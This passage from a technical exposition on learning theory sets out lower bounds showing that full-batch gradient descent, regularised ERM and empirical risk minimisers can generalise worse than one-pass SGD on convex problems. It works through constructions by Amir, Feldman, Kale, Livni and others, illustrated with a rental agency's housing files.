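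λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ (2/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖, and therefore ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2/(λn).

The method is uniformly stable, and its expected generalisation gap is at most 2/(λn). Its empirical risk is at most F_λ(ŵ) ≤ F_λ(w⋆) ≤ F_S(w⋆) + λ/2. Together,

E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) ≤ λ/2 + 2/(λn).

With λ = 2/√n, the guarantee for regularised ERM is 2/√n, in any dimension and for losses with kinks. For 10,000 flats, λ and the guarantee are both 0.02, which is twice the guarantee for one-pass SGD. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this order in the same paper that showed how badly unregularised ERM can do.

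### A small training error is not enough

In practice the agency stops at a point where F_λ is still some amount Δ above its minimum. Take the files with blank fields and the square-root loss, so that the best description is w = 0 and F_λ also has its minimum there. Suppose field 5 is untested, and set w(5) = √(2Δ/λ) and all other coordinates to zero. The empirical risk is still 0 and the penalty is Δ, so the training error is Δ. A new file has a value for field 5 half of the time, so the excess risk is half of w(5), which is

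√(Δ/(2λ)).

*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) gives an example of this kind. With λ = 0.02, a training error of 0.0001 allows an excess risk of 0.05, and a training error of 0.000001 still allows 0.005. The excess risk cannot be much larger, because a point with training error Δ is at most √(2Δ/λ) from the minimiser and the loss has slope at most 1.

Amir and colleagues give the rule that a test error of ε requires a training error of about ε². A training error that small is necessary but not sufficient. The penalty can itself cause an error of order λ, so λ must be at most of order ε, and the formula then requires Δ to be of order ε³. With λ = ε = 0.01 and Δ = ε², the example above has an excess risk of 0.07, which is seven times ε.

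### GD on the regularised objective

The example shows that a bad point with small training error exists, but GD might avoid it. Amir and colleagues prove that it need not. They study GD on F_λ with a standard step size for such objectives, η_t = 2/(λ(t + 1)). Write g_t for the gradient of F_S at w_t. Without the projection, a step is

w_{t+1} = (1 − 2/(t + 1))·w_t − (2/(λ(t + 1)))·g_t.

Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) gives

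t(t + 1)·w_{t+1} = (t − 1)t·w_t − (2t/λ)·g_t.

The left-hand side at one step reappears as the first term on the right at the next, so we can add up the steps:

w_{T+1} = −(2/(λT(T + 1)))·(g_1 + 2g_2 + … + T·g_T).

The weights 2t/(T(T + 1)) add up to 1, so GD's iterate is always −1/λ times a weighted average of its past gradients. With λ = 0.02, the factor 1/λ is 50, so GD ends near 0 only if the gradients in this average cancel almost completely.

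On the instance with untested coordinates, each gradient after the first step is a unit vector along a new untested coordinate, apart from the tiny drift. These vectors are all at right angles, so they cannot cancel. Their weighted average has length about 1.15/√T, so GD ends about 1.15/(λ√T) from the best parameter. Since a new file has values for half of the coordinates, the excess risk is about 0.82/(λ√T). The table shows the results for λ = 0.02.

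| Steps T | Distance from 0 | Training error on F_λ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.58 | 0.0033 | 0.41 |
| 10⁶ | 0.058 | 0.000033 | 0.041 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0058 | 0.00000033 | 0.0041 |

After 10,000 steps the training error is well below 0.01, but the excess risk is 0.41, the same as for unpenalised GD at the usual settings. Averaging the iterates with weights proportional to t, as Amir and colleagues do, reduces the distance by only 6%. The projection also changes little. The first steps are long enough to leave the ball, but this stops after about 1/λ² steps (2,500 here), and by step 10,000 the projection changes the distance by well under 1%.

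The penalty causes excess risk on a much simpler problem. Suppose every example has the loss −(λ/2)·w(1), with λ at most 1. The best parameter in the ball has w(1) = 1, but the regularised objective in this coordinate is −(λ/2)·w(1) + (λ/2)·w(1)², which is minimised at w(1) = ½. GD reaches this minimum in one step and stays there, so its excess risk is λ/4.

Choosing whichever instance is worse, Amir and colleagues obtain a lower bound for every λ, T and n, in a dimension of at least nT·2ⁿ⁺⁵:

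E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) ≥ c · min{1/(λ√T) + λ, 1}.

The known upper bound has the same two terms and a third, 1/(λn), which is no larger than 1/(λ√T) until T exceeds n². An excess risk of ε requires λ to be at most of order ε, and T must then be at least of order 1/ε⁴. For the rate 1/√n, this means order n² steps, as many as GD needs without a penalty. With the constants calculated above and the loss rescaled to slope 1, the requirement is about 0.009/ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, this is about 930,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for one-pass SGD.

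The cause is unfinished optimisation. Without a penalty, the upper bound for GD contains the term ηT/n, which grows with training. With a fixed penalty, more steps only help, because they bring GD closer to a minimiser known to generalise. Amir and colleagues say the same analysis works for the step size 1/(λt) with a plain average, and for a constant step size of about 1/(λT). They also cite a result by Sridharan and colleagues that in linear models, the test error of a regularised objective is proportional to its training error. The agency's rent predictions use a linear model, so its original problem does not have this difficulty.

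Plain GD with n² tiny steps also reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n, but this can't be explained in general by small steps imitating a fixed penalty. Dauber and colleagues showed in 2020 that for any penalty fixed before seeing the data, there are convex problems on which GD does not converge to the regularised solution at any reasonable step size.

### Any method that sees only full-batch gradients

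Amir and colleagues left open whether a better first-order method could minimise the empirical risk, with or without a penalty, and learn in fewer steps. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) proves that none can. In its model, a method submits a point w and receives F_S(w) and ∇F_S(w), always for the same sample S. It may choose the next point by any rule, including a randomised one, based on the values and gradients received so far. The model covers momentum, line search, adaptive step sizes, mirror descent, added noise and any penalty that does not depend on the data. It excludes every method that uses the gradient of a single example or of a small batch.

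The instance for GD cannot prove such a result, because its best parameter is 0, where GD starts. A method that never moves would be perfect. The new instance therefore has a coordinate that rewards movement:

f(w; z) = √(z(1)·h(w(1))² + … + z(d)·h(w(d))²) + γ⟨v_z, w⟩ + max{0, w(1), …, w(d + 1)} + ε·w(d + 2).

The first two terms are the square-root loss and the drift that marks the untested coordinates. The best parameter is now close to −1 in coordinate d + 2 and 0 elsewhere, and its population risk is about −ε.

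The first class consists of methods whose points are combinations of the gradients they have received, such as GD with or without the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Amir, Carmon and colleagues show by induction that, apart from the drift, every gradient such a method receives is e_i + ε·e_{d+2}, where e_i is the unit vector along an untested coordinate i. The useful direction e_{d+2} is present from the first gradient, but always with a much larger component along an untested coordinate.

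A method that has made T queries can therefore only reach points of the form

w = −b_1(e_{i_1} + ε·e_{d+2}) − … − b_T(e_{i_T} + ε·e_{d+2}).

Let the b's be non-negative with sum B. (Negative ones only reduce the reward.) The reward term lowers the risk by ε²B. The error term raises it by at least half the length of the vector (b_1, …, b_T), and T numbers with sum B have a length of at least B/√T. So

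F(w) ≥ B·(1/(2√T) − ε²).

If T is at most 1/(4ε⁴), this is nonnegative, and the method has an excess risk of about ε. To cross the ball in the useful direction, the method must give its gradients a total weight of 1/ε. The side effects are small enough only if it spreads this weight over more than 1/(4ε⁴) untested coordinates.

Coordinate d + 1 is an exception because it appears in the maximum but not in the error term. It provides an answer to the first query, when all coordinates tie at 0. A method can move along it without increasing the error term, but the ball limits the gain to ε², so the excess risk is still at least ε − ε². After rescaling to slope 1, methods of this kind need about 1/(16ε⁴) queries, or 6 million for ε = 0.01.

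Other methods can leave the span of the gradients. For example, a method that always outputs −1 in coordinate d + 2 solves the problem without any query. Amir, Carmon and colleagues therefore place the instance in a space of much higher dimension and rotate it at random. Because the method does not know the rotation, any part of its query that does not come from earlier gradients is almost orthogonal to every direction that matters, and the answer is the same as if that part were missing. Small fixed offsets inside the maximum, larger than any remaining component along those directions, keep such a component from breaking a tie and revealing a new coordinate too early. For every method, at least one rotation must be bad, so the hard instance may depend on the method.

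Any full-batch method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries to reach an excess risk of ε. For the rate 1/√n, this means n² queries, or n³ single-example gradients, whereas one-pass SGD uses n such gradients. GD reaches this rate with T = n² and η of order n^{−3/2}, so no other full-batch method can improve on its worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. The bound also holds for methods that use second derivatives, and for methods that smooth the loss but only have access to full-batch gradients.

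Like the GD proof, this proof assumes that each example's subgradient depends only on w and that example, and it requires a dimension polynomial in 2ⁿ, T and 1/ε. Even for 20 files and 20 queries, the rotated space has more than 10²³ dimensions. For plain GD, *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) later proved a tight bound in a dimension polynomial in n and T.

Amir, Carmon and colleagues relate their theorem to experiments by Keskar and colleagues and others, in which small batches generalise better than large ones for the same number of steps. Wu and colleagues had proposed adding noise to full-batch GD to recover the benefit of small batches, but generating their noise requires access to individual examples. The theorem shows that this access is necessary in the worst case, because noise that does not depend on the data cannot help. The agreement between theorem and experiments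 does not show that the same mechanism explains both, since the experiments use neural networks and the theorem concerns worst-case convex problems.

### Losses that are convex only on average

As Kale and colleagues point out, all these bounds concern the number of steps, not the number of examples. To find a problem on which GD needs more examples than SGD however long it runs, they weaken the assumption of convexity. They require only the population risk F to be convex. The loss on a single example need not be, provided the variance of its gradient is bounded.

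The guarantee for one-pass SGD still holds because the expected gradient on a fresh example at w_t is ∇F(w_t), and the proof needs only the inequality F(w_t) − F(w⋆) ≤ ⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w⋆⟩, which follows from the convexity of F. The guarantee for full-batch methods no longer holds, because F_S may no longer be convex and may have very low values far from w⋆.

The loss is

f(w; z) = y‖(w − α) ⊙ x‖,

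where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the agency's terms, α is the true description of the typical flat. The vector x has a 1 for every field that has a value in the file and a 0 for every blank, each with probability ½. The label y is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. In 40% of the files, then, a sign error makes a larger mistake count as a better result. On average the correct files outweigh the others:

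F(w) = 0.2·E‖(w − α) ⊙ x‖ ≥ 0.1·‖w − α‖.

This is convex, with its minimum of 0 at w = α.

Suppose five files have the labels +, −, +, +, −. A field that is blank in the first, third and fourth files and has a value in the other two looks ideal, because moving w along it lowers the loss on both files with y = −1 without raising it on the files with y = +1. A given field has this pattern with probability 1/32, or 2⁻ⁿ for n files. With about 2.3·2ⁿ fields, there is a 90% probability that at least one is misleading in this way.

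Let e_m be the unit vector along a misleading field and α another unit vector. At w = α + s·e_m the empirical risk is about −0.4s, so it has no minimum without a ball constraint or a penalty. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the minimum along e_m is at s = 0.4/λ. The penalty also pulls the weight on α's own field from 1 towards 0, with strength λ. Only the correct files with a value for that field, about 30% of all files, counteract a small move. To keep the weight at 1, λ must be at most about 0.3, so s is at least 1.3. At λ = 0.3, the weight on the misleading field lowers the regularised objective by 0.27 and raises the population risk by 0.13.

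### Why every fixed regulariser fails

Kale and colleagues extend this to any regulariser R, a function of w that the user chooses before seeing the data and adds to the empirical risk. For each field k, they find the smallest value of R within a small distance r of the unit vector e_k, and they let α be the unit vector for which this value is largest. Then, whichever field m is misleading, some point near e_m has a penalty no higher than that of any point near α.

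In a large sample, the empirical risk is about −0.18 at e_m and 0 at α. Its slope is at most 1, so it changes by at most r within distance r of either point. If r is 0.09, a point near e_m has a lower regularised objective than every point near α. The regularised minimiser is therefore more than 0.09 away from α and has an excess risk of at least 0.009, however large n is. The constant in the published proof is 1/20,000, because the proof has to allow for unlucky samples and uses loose bounds. Even with a lower bound of 0.009, one-pass SGD has a better guarantee only from about 12,000 files onwards.

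The argument still works if the user multiplies R by a factor chosen after seeing the data, because the factor does not change which of the two penalties is larger. No such theorem would hold if R could depend arbitrarily on the data, because the user could run SGD first and choose an R with its minimum at SGD's output. Kale and colleagues conclude that, for problems of this kind, no fixed regulariser can even approximately explain why SGD works.

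This failure cannot occur when the loss is convex on every example. The stability calculation for the exact regularised minimiser also shows that the smallest empirical risk in the unit ball is, in expectation, at most 2/√n below F(w⋆). Koren and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds when losses are convex only on average. Here the empirical risk at e_m stays 0.18 below the best population risk at every sample size.

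### GD with any step size and any number of steps

GD can stop before it reaches a minimiser, so Kale and colleagues need a separate argument for it. They first combine two instances in separate coordinates and show that GD has excess risk of order η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n on the result, up to logarithmic factors. GD can still achieve excess risk of order 1/√n on this combined instance by taking very small steps, so they add a third problem on which GD gets stuck when its steps are small.

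It has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and the loss

f(w; z) = n^{−3/8}·max{−w, −1} + y·h(w − β).

The first term slopes gently down to its minimum at w = 1. The function h is a narrow zigzag with slopes ±n^{5/8}, and β is its random position between ¼ and ¾. The sign y is fair and random, so the zigzags cancel in the population risk. In the empirical risk each zigzag is divided by n, so its slopes are ±n^{−3/8}. On part of the zigzag this exactly cancels the downward slope of the first term, so the empirical risk is flat over a stretch of width n^{−5/4}/32. If GD lands there, its gradient is zero and it stops short of ¾, with an excess risk of at least n^{−3/8}/4. Each zigzag affects SGD only at the step that uses its file, and w is almost never at the zigzag's position at that step.

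Kale and colleagues show that GD cannot step over the first flat stretches if η is below n^{−5/4}/64. For larger η they return to the sum η√T + 1/(ηT). For every T, this sum is at least of order η^{1/3}, which is n^{−5/12} at η = n^{−5/4}. So there is one problem on which GD's excess risk is at least about n^{−5/12} for every step size and every T, while one-pass SGD achieves 1/√n. For 10,000 files, the two rates are 0.022 and 0.010.

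These figures omit large logarithmic factors, given as log² n in the paper's introduction and log⁴ n in its proof. With the latter, the lower bound exceeds 1/√n only when n is above roughly 10¹¹⁷. The exponent is conservative, however, because the slope of the empirical risk near the first zigzags is at most 2n^{−3/8}. GD's steps are therefore much shorter than η, and the trap works for η up to n^{−7/8}/64. The same calculation then gives n^{−3/8} instead of n^{−5/12}, up to logarithms.

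### How much the weaker assumption matters

If every example has a convex Lipschitz loss, n² steps of GD are enough for the rate 1/√n, so no bound of this kind can hold. The separation in sample size therefore depends on the weaker assumption. That assumption is arguably the natural one for SGD, since the proof for SGD uses nothing more. But it allows losses that fall as the fit to some examples gets worse. The agency's absolute and squared errors are convex for every flat, so the n^{−5/12} bound gives no reason to prefer SGD to GD with these losses.

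The weaker assumption restricts the distribution as well as the loss. If more than half of the files had the wrong sign, F would no longer be convex and SGD would lose its guarantee. Kale and colleagues therefore construct a second problem that is learnable for every distribution, with a worst-case rate they can choose. If that rate is n^{−1/8}, SGD attains it on all distributions and improves to 1/√n when F is convex. For every regulariser, regularised ERM has excess risk of at least order n^{−1/4} on one of these convex cases.

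Kale and colleagues also give an example with a two-layer neural network that applies a ReLU after each layer. Its population risk is not convex, but it satisfies F(w) − F(w⋆) ≤ ½⟨∇F(w), w − w⋆⟩, which is enough for the fresh-sample argument. SGD therefore reaches excess risk of order 1/√n, while an ERM has excess risk bounded below by a constant with probability at least 0.9 when the dimension is at least 2ⁿ. Each first-layer unit receives only one input, and Kale and colleagues leave open whether the same gap occurs in fully connected networks.

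## Bringing the dimension down to the sample size

The instances on which GD and other full-batch methods fail need a dimension exponential in n, so they only rule out learning from fewer than about log d examples. They are consistent with GD at its usual settings learning well from a few hundred examples in every realistic dimension.

An instance on which some ERM has constant excess risk needs at least on the order of n dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. This follows from a bound in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023), which proves that every ERM has an excess risk of at most order d/n + 1/√n, again up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 flats and 100 weights this rate is 0.02, so even the worst ERM does fairly well. Later constructions reach this limit on the dimension, for ERMs and also for GD.

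### Many directions in few dimensions

The example of files with blank fields needed about 2ⁿ fields because each field is blank in all n files with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each field had its own coordinate axis, at right angles to the others. In *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman (2016) keeps the 2ⁿ candidate directions but lets them be only roughly at right angles, so they fit in far fewer dimensions.

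There are 2^d vectors of length 1 whose d entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two random ones is a sum of d random signs divided by d, and it exceeds ½ with probability at most e^{−d/8}. We choose vectors one at a time, and after each choice we discard every vector whose inner product with the chosen one exceeds ½. Each choice discards at most a fraction e^{−d/8} of the vectors, so we can make at least e^{d/8} choices, which is more than 2^{d/6}. Setting d = 6n therefore gives at least 2ⁿ candidates. With 10,000 flats, d is 60,000.

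An example is now a random set V that contains each candidate with probability ½, and its loss is

f(w; V) = max{½, the largest ⟨u, w⟩ over the candidates u in V}.

This loss is convex with slope at most 1. At w = u the loss is 1 if V contains u and ½ if it does not, so every candidate has a population risk of ¾. The lowest population risk is ½, at w = 0. With at least 2ⁿ candidates, the probability that some candidate u₀ is in none of the n sets is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This u₀ has an empirical risk of ½, the minimum possible, so it is an ERM with an excess risk of ¼.

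When d is smaller than n, Feldman puts each candidate into V with a lower probability α, so that some candidate is still in none of the n sets. This works for α up to about d/(16n). A new example then penalises u₀ only with probability α, and the excess risk is α/2, which is about d/(32n) at the largest α. The bound of Carmon and colleagues has the same dependence on d/n.

A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights does not remove the bad ERM. Feldman moves the instance to a region where all weights are positive, so the penalty is linear there, and cancels it by subtracting the same linear function from every loss. Without the limit on the slope, some ERM can fail in two dimensions however large the sample, even if the losses must stay between −1 and 1.

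### Why gradient descent stays at zero

GD never finds u₀ on this instance. When w has norm below ½, every ⟨u, w⟩ is below ½, so each example's loss is constant near 0. GD starts at 0, which is the best parameter, and stays there because the gradient is zero. Feldman pointed out that 0 is a good ERM and asked whether there is an instance of this size whose only ERM is bad. He also asked whether the bad ERM can have a noticeably lower empirical risk than every good parameter, so that GD would find it in a reasonable number of steps.

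The previous instances used a small drift to mark the untested coordinates, which does not work here. There, one file with a value in field 5 was enough to rule out field 5, so each coordinate could have its own drift. Here there are 2ⁿ candidates but only 6n coordinates, and every candidate uses all of them. Finding out which candidate the sample does not penalise requires the whole sample. The candidates also overlap, so several steps towards different ones can add up to a large inner product with a candidate that the sample does penalise.

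### One small step in each of many copies

Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, avoid the overlap by using T copies of Feldman's function, each with its own 178n coordinates. They lower the threshold from ½ to 3η/32, so a single step is enough to cross it. The loss combines the copies as the square root of the sum of their squares. GD then has to take one small step towards the same u₀ in every copy.

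A further convex term passes the movement from one copy to the next. If w^(k) is the part of w in copy k, the term is the largest value, over all candidates u and all k, of

(3/8)·⟨u, w^(k)⟩ − ½·⟨u, w^(k+1)⟩.

Suppose copy k is at (η/2)u₀ and copy k + 1 is still at 0. The maximum is attained at u₀ and k, so the next step lowers copy k to (η/8)u₀ and raises copy k + 1 to (η/2)u₀. Each later step does the same one copy further on. At the end, nearly all copies are at (η/8)u₀, just above the threshold. A new example whose set contains u₀ has a loss of about √T·η/8, and any other has a loss of √T·3η/32. The excess risk is half the difference, about η√T/64, for a loss with slope up to 5.

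The construction must still point the first copy towards u₀. Each example also carries a random slot number between 1 and n², and each slot has two coordinates. A linear term in the loss moves the two coordinates of the example's slot to a point that encodes its set V. The n examples all land in different slots with probability about 61%, and in that case the slots record the whole sample after one step of GD. The last term in the loss is a maximum over all possible samples. The actual sample attains this maximum, so the gradient includes a tiny push towards a candidate that the sample misses.

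The total dimension is about 178nT + 2n². With T = n this is about 180n², or 18 billion for 10,000 flats, although the theorem is stated only for T above 10 million. The lower bound is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), the same as Amir and colleagues proved in exponential dimension, and it holds with probability at least 1/6. It implies that GD at its usual settings needs at least on the order of √d examples.

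### An oracle that sees the whole sample

Livni closed the remaining gap between √d and d in two steps. At a kink, several subgradients are valid, and a rule called an oracle chooses one. An ordinary oracle may use only w and the current example. Livni first lets the oracle depend on the whole sample, which makes it easy to steer GD to a poor solution. A separate argument then replaces this sample-dependent oracle with an ordinary loss.

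The candidates are now vectors of zeros and ones, each with at least 7d/16 ones, and any two share at most 5d/16 of them. The kinks come from the function

N(w) = max{0, −w(i) for every i, w(j) − w(i) for every i < j}.

N is zero whenever the weights are non-negative and never increase from left to right. N also has a nonzero subgradient at many such points. The oracle looks up a candidate u₀ that the sample misses and uses only the coordinates where u₀ is 1. If two neighbouring weights are equal and positive, it shifts η from the right weight to the left. Otherwise it raises the first zero weight by η. With three coordinates, the path is as follows.

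| Step | Weights, in units of η | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | raise the first |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | raise the second |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | shift from second to first |
| 4 | (2, 1, 0) | raise the second |
| 5 | (2, 1, 1) | raise the third |
| 6 | (2, 2, 0) | shift from third to second |
| 7 | (3, 1, 0) | shift from second to first |
| 8 | (3, 1, 1) | raise the third |
| 9 | (3, 2, 0) | shift from third to second |
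| 10 | (3, 2, 1) | raise the third |

Raising a zero weight adds η² to the squared distance from 0, and shifting η between two equal weights adds 2η², so after T steps GD is at least η√T from its start. The path lasts d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 steps on d coordinates. If the oracle could only raise weights from 0 to η, it would run out of moves after d steps, at a distance of η√d. With the staircase, GD can move a constant distance with η = 1/√T even when T is of order d³. For smaller T, Livni treats blocks of coordinates as single coordinates.

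Throughout the path, N equals 0, its minimum, and Feldman's function does not penalise GD on any training example. The margin for the second fact is small because the weights are uneven and another candidate may share the heaviest of them with u₀. In the worst case, that candidate's inner product with w is 45 units, while that of u₀ is 49. The threshold has to lie between the two, so a new example that contains u₀ exceeds it by only a few units, which is one reason the constant in the result is small.

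### Writing the sample into one coordinate

An ordinary loss can imitate the oracle if the position of GD reveals the sample. Livni adds a coordinate x and the term

(γ/2)·(x² − 2α(z)x),

where γ is tiny and α(z) is a number fixed in advance for each possible example z. At every step x moves slightly towards the average of α over the sample. If no rational combination of the numbers α(z) is zero, except the trivial one, then x takes a different value for every combination of sample and step. It serves as a fingerprint of the run so far.

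Across all samples and steps, GD can reach only finitely many states. For a fixed example z, each state gives a plane that equals the loss of z at that state and has the slope the oracle would return there. The new loss of z is the maximum of these planes, so it is convex and its slope stays bounded. At a state with fingerprint x, the plane from a state with fingerprint x′ is lower than the state's own plane by at least (γ/2)(x − x′)². A single plane is therefore highest, so the gradient is unique and equals the oracle's choice. GD on the new loss never reaches a kink, so it follows the staircase whatever rule it uses at kinks.

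The whole conversion costs one dimension. Livni obtains, with probability at least one half,

F(w̄) − F(0) ≥ c · min{d/(1032n), 1} · min{η√(min{d³/136, T}), 1},

with c = 1/139,264. The same holds for the last iterate and for the average of any number of final iterates.

In a dimension of order n + T^{1/3}, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT), capped at a constant. At n = 10,000, even n² steps add only about 460 to this dimension, before constants. For η = 1/√T and T up to order n^{1.5}, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order d/n + 1/√n. This matches the upper bound of Carmon and colleagues for every ERM, so in the worst case GD at its usual settings is no better than the worst ERM.

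The constant c is so small that the bound exceeds the one-pass SGD guarantee only when there are hundreds of billions of examples. The fingerprint also relies on exact arithmetic, because a 64-bit number can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, far fewer than the number of possible samples. These are weaknesses of the proof and don't change the rate, but a simulation of this instance on an ordinary computer would not show the effect. Vansover-Hager and colleagues later adapted the sample-dependent oracle to multi-pass SGD.

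### An instance on which every ERM fails

On Livni's instance, the parameter 0 still has low excess risk and nearly minimal empirical risk, so a different choice among the parameters that fit the sample well could still succeed. Burla and Livni answered Feldman's questions with an instance in 6n dimensions. With probability at least one half, its ERM is unique, and every parameter whose empirical risk is within a small multiple of n^{−1.5} of the minimum, including the ERM, has constant excess risk.

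Suppose the city has 2n types of flat, all equally common, and each file records only the type. A sample of n files covers about 39% of the types. The parameter consists of a message block w_m, with one weight per type, and a code block w_c, with 4n weights. The message block records which types the sample contains, and the code block holds the bad parameter.

A file of type i pushes message weight i by 1/n − 2 and every other message weight by 1/n. These pushes average to zero over all types, so they do not affect the population risk. But over a sample, the message weight of a type that occurs m times receives a total push of 1 − 2m. The table shows a sample of three files, with types 2, 5 and 2, in a city with six types.

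| Type | Files of this type | Total push | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | + |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | − |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | + |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | + |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | − |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | + |

The signs of the message weights therefore indicate which types are missing. Each type has its own weight, so this record needs no hidden digits, unlike Livni's fingerprint.

The code block uses the second version of Feldman's function, which he designed to answer another objection, that describing one example in the first version takes about 2^{d/6} bits. The second version needs only log d bits per example and computing time proportional to d. It uses an error-correcting code G, which turns every pattern v of 2n signs into a codeword of 4n signs, so that any two codewords differ in at least a fraction ρ of their positions. An example of type i penalises w_c for pointing towards any codeword whose pattern has a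 plus at i. The sample's sign pattern v has a minus at every type in the sample and a plus at every missing type, so no training example penalises its codeword G(v). A new flat belongs to a missing type, and therefore penalises G(v), with probability at least ½.

The two blocks still have to interact. Burla and Livni use a link function, which is the same for every example:

p(w) = max over all sign patterns v of γ_m⟨v, w_m⟩ − γ_c⟨Ḡ(v), w_c⟩,

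where Ḡ(v) is the codeword scaled to length 1, and the loss contains max{p(w), 0}. As a maximum of linear functions, p is convex. Since γ_c is much smaller than γ_m, the maximum is at the pattern that matches the signs of w_m. The gradient at that pattern pushes w_c towards Ḡ(v), the codeword that the sample never tests. Weak quadratic terms with curvatures λ_m and λ_c keep both blocks bounded, and the minimiser has

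w_c = (γ_c/λ_c)·Ḡ(v).

With γ_c/λ_c = 1/3, the excess risk is at least ρ/12. The slope of the loss may be as large as 7, so we divide the loss by 7, which lowers the bound to ρ/84. Codes with ρ = 0.1 exist, and for them the bound is about 0.0012. This is larger than the 1/√n rate of one-pass SGD once n exceeds about 700,000.

The quadratic terms also explain why near-minimisers fail. If the empirical risk has curvature at least λ in every direction, any parameter whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum lies within √(2ε/λ) of the minimiser. Here λ is of order n^{−1.5}, so if ε is a small enough multiple of n^{−1.5}, the parameter is close enough to the minimiser that its excess risk is still of constant order. For 10,000 flats, n^{−1.5} is one millionth.

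The exponent 1.5 comes from the link. If one weight in v has the wrong sign, the message part of p falls by 2γ_m times the size of that weight. The 2n message weights must fit into the unit ball, so each has size of order 1/√n. The link must also be no stronger than the pushes from the sample, which can be as small as 1/n per weight, so γ_m is at most of order 1/n. The message part is therefore larger at the correct pattern by only order n^{−1.5}. The code part must not outweigh this difference, so γ_c, and with it the curvature λ_c, can be at most of order n^{−1.5}.

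For stronger curvature, with λ between n^{−1.5} and n^{−0.5}, the same construction gives an excess risk of order 1/(λn^{1.5}) for the ERM. The stability argument for regularised ERM gives an upper bound of order 1/(λn), which is larger by a factor of √n.

Burla and Livni relate the theorem to a debate about large neural networks. Some researchers suggest that a typical solution that fits the data generalises, whichever algorithm finds it. Chiang and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment of picking a random solution that fits the data. On the instance above, every solution that fits closely enough generalises poorly, yet one-pass SGD learns well. Convexity alone therefore does not make typical good fits generalise, but we cannot infer from this instance what happens in large neural networks.

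### Long training inside the unit ball

With a small enough step size η, GD has optimisation error of order 1/(ηT). GD is therefore one of the near-minimisers that fail once the horizon T is well above n^{1.5}.

For shorter horizons Burla and Livni follow the path directly. The first step writes the message into w_m. From then on, each step moves w_c by about ηγ_c towards the bad codeword, so after T steps it is about ηTγ_c from 0. The link keeps pointing to the right codeword as long as γ_c times this distance stays below the margin of order n^{−1.5}. The largest γ_c that satisfies this condition is of order 1/√(ηT·n^{1.5}), and the distance is then

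ηTγ_c = √(ηT/n^{1.5}).

The excess risk is of the same order for every horizon above √n. Below √n, the formula would exceed the upper bound ηT/n, so it cannot hold there.

The upper bound of Bassily and colleagues is of order η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. The last term is the largest once T exceeds n² and ηT exceeds √n. The table compares this upper bound with the lower bound, leaving out constants, for n = 10,000, where n^{1.5} is a million.

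| Horizon ηT | Lower bound √(ηT/n^{1.5}) | Upper bound ηT/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

The excess risk can never exceed 2, so in the last row both bounds are of constant order and the upper one is vacuous. The gap between the bounds is widest at ηT = n, where they differ by a factor of n^{1/4}, or 10 for the agency. An agency that trains for a hundred times the best horizon might have ten times the best excess risk, or a model no better than a guess. The table shows only rates, and with the constants in the proof and ρ = 0.1, the lower bound is several hundred thousand times smaller than the table suggests.

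### Open questions

The exact order of GD's excess risk between the horizons √n and n^{1.5} is unknown. Livni asked whether GD can learn at a rate independent of the dimension when ηT/n does not tend to zero, where stability gives no guarantee. The new bound rules this out from n^{1.5} onwards, but at ηT = n the bound is only n^{−1/4}, so learning is still possible there. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026), which studies GD with rounded parameters, also notes that there are no tight bounds on the generalisation error of ordinary GD on losses with kinks.

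A similar gap exists for ERMs. Every problem has a parameter that generalises and whose empirical risk is within order 1/√n of the minimum, for example the regularised ERM. Burla and Livni show that all parameters within order n^{−1.5} of the minimum can fail to generalise. For 10,000 flats, the gap runs from 0.000001 to 0.01. In dimensions d below n, Livni's bound is a product of d/n and η√T, and nobody has shown whether small steps reduce the risk of GD by both factors at once.

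Less is known about smooth losses. The loss of Schliserman, Sherman and Koren is differentiable everywhere, but its gradient changes direction over a tiny distance, so its smoothness constant β is very large. Feldman gives a version with β = 1, in which some ERM has an excess risk of 1/128 in 6n dimensions. Zero minimises the loss on every example in this version, so GD again stays at the best parameter. Burla and Livni call extending their lower bounds to smooth losses an important challenge.

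A rough calculation suggests that every ERM still fails if we round off the kinks. To round a function φ with slope at most 1, we replace its value at w with the minimum of φ(u) + (β/2)‖u − w‖² over u. The result is β-smooth and lies at most 1/(2β) below φ. In the link function, this rounding affects only message weights within about 1/(2βn) of zero, whereas every message weight at the minimiser is at least of order 1/√n. The training examples' part of Feldman's function is flat around the minimiser and stays flat after rounding. The minimiser therefore does not move, and its penalty on a missing type falls from ρ/6 by at most 1/(2β). With β = 6/ρ, or 60 for ρ = 0.1, at least half of the penalty remains.

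If this is right, GD on smooth losses also has constant excess risk at horizons well above n^{1.5}. This would not determine the rate at shorter horizons, where the code block stays closer to 0 and the rounding removes a larger share of the penalty.

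## Stochastic gradient descent in its first and second pass over the data

The instances on which GD fails all depend on its first step, which uses every example and can therefore encode the whole sample in the parameter. SGD uses one example per step, so during its first pass the parameter can only encode the examples already used. On every convex problem, the average of the iterates from this pass has an excess risk of order 1/√n. The first pass can still leave SGD with a very poor fit to its training data without harming its performance on new data, but a second pass can make that performance worse.

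### A poor fit to the training data

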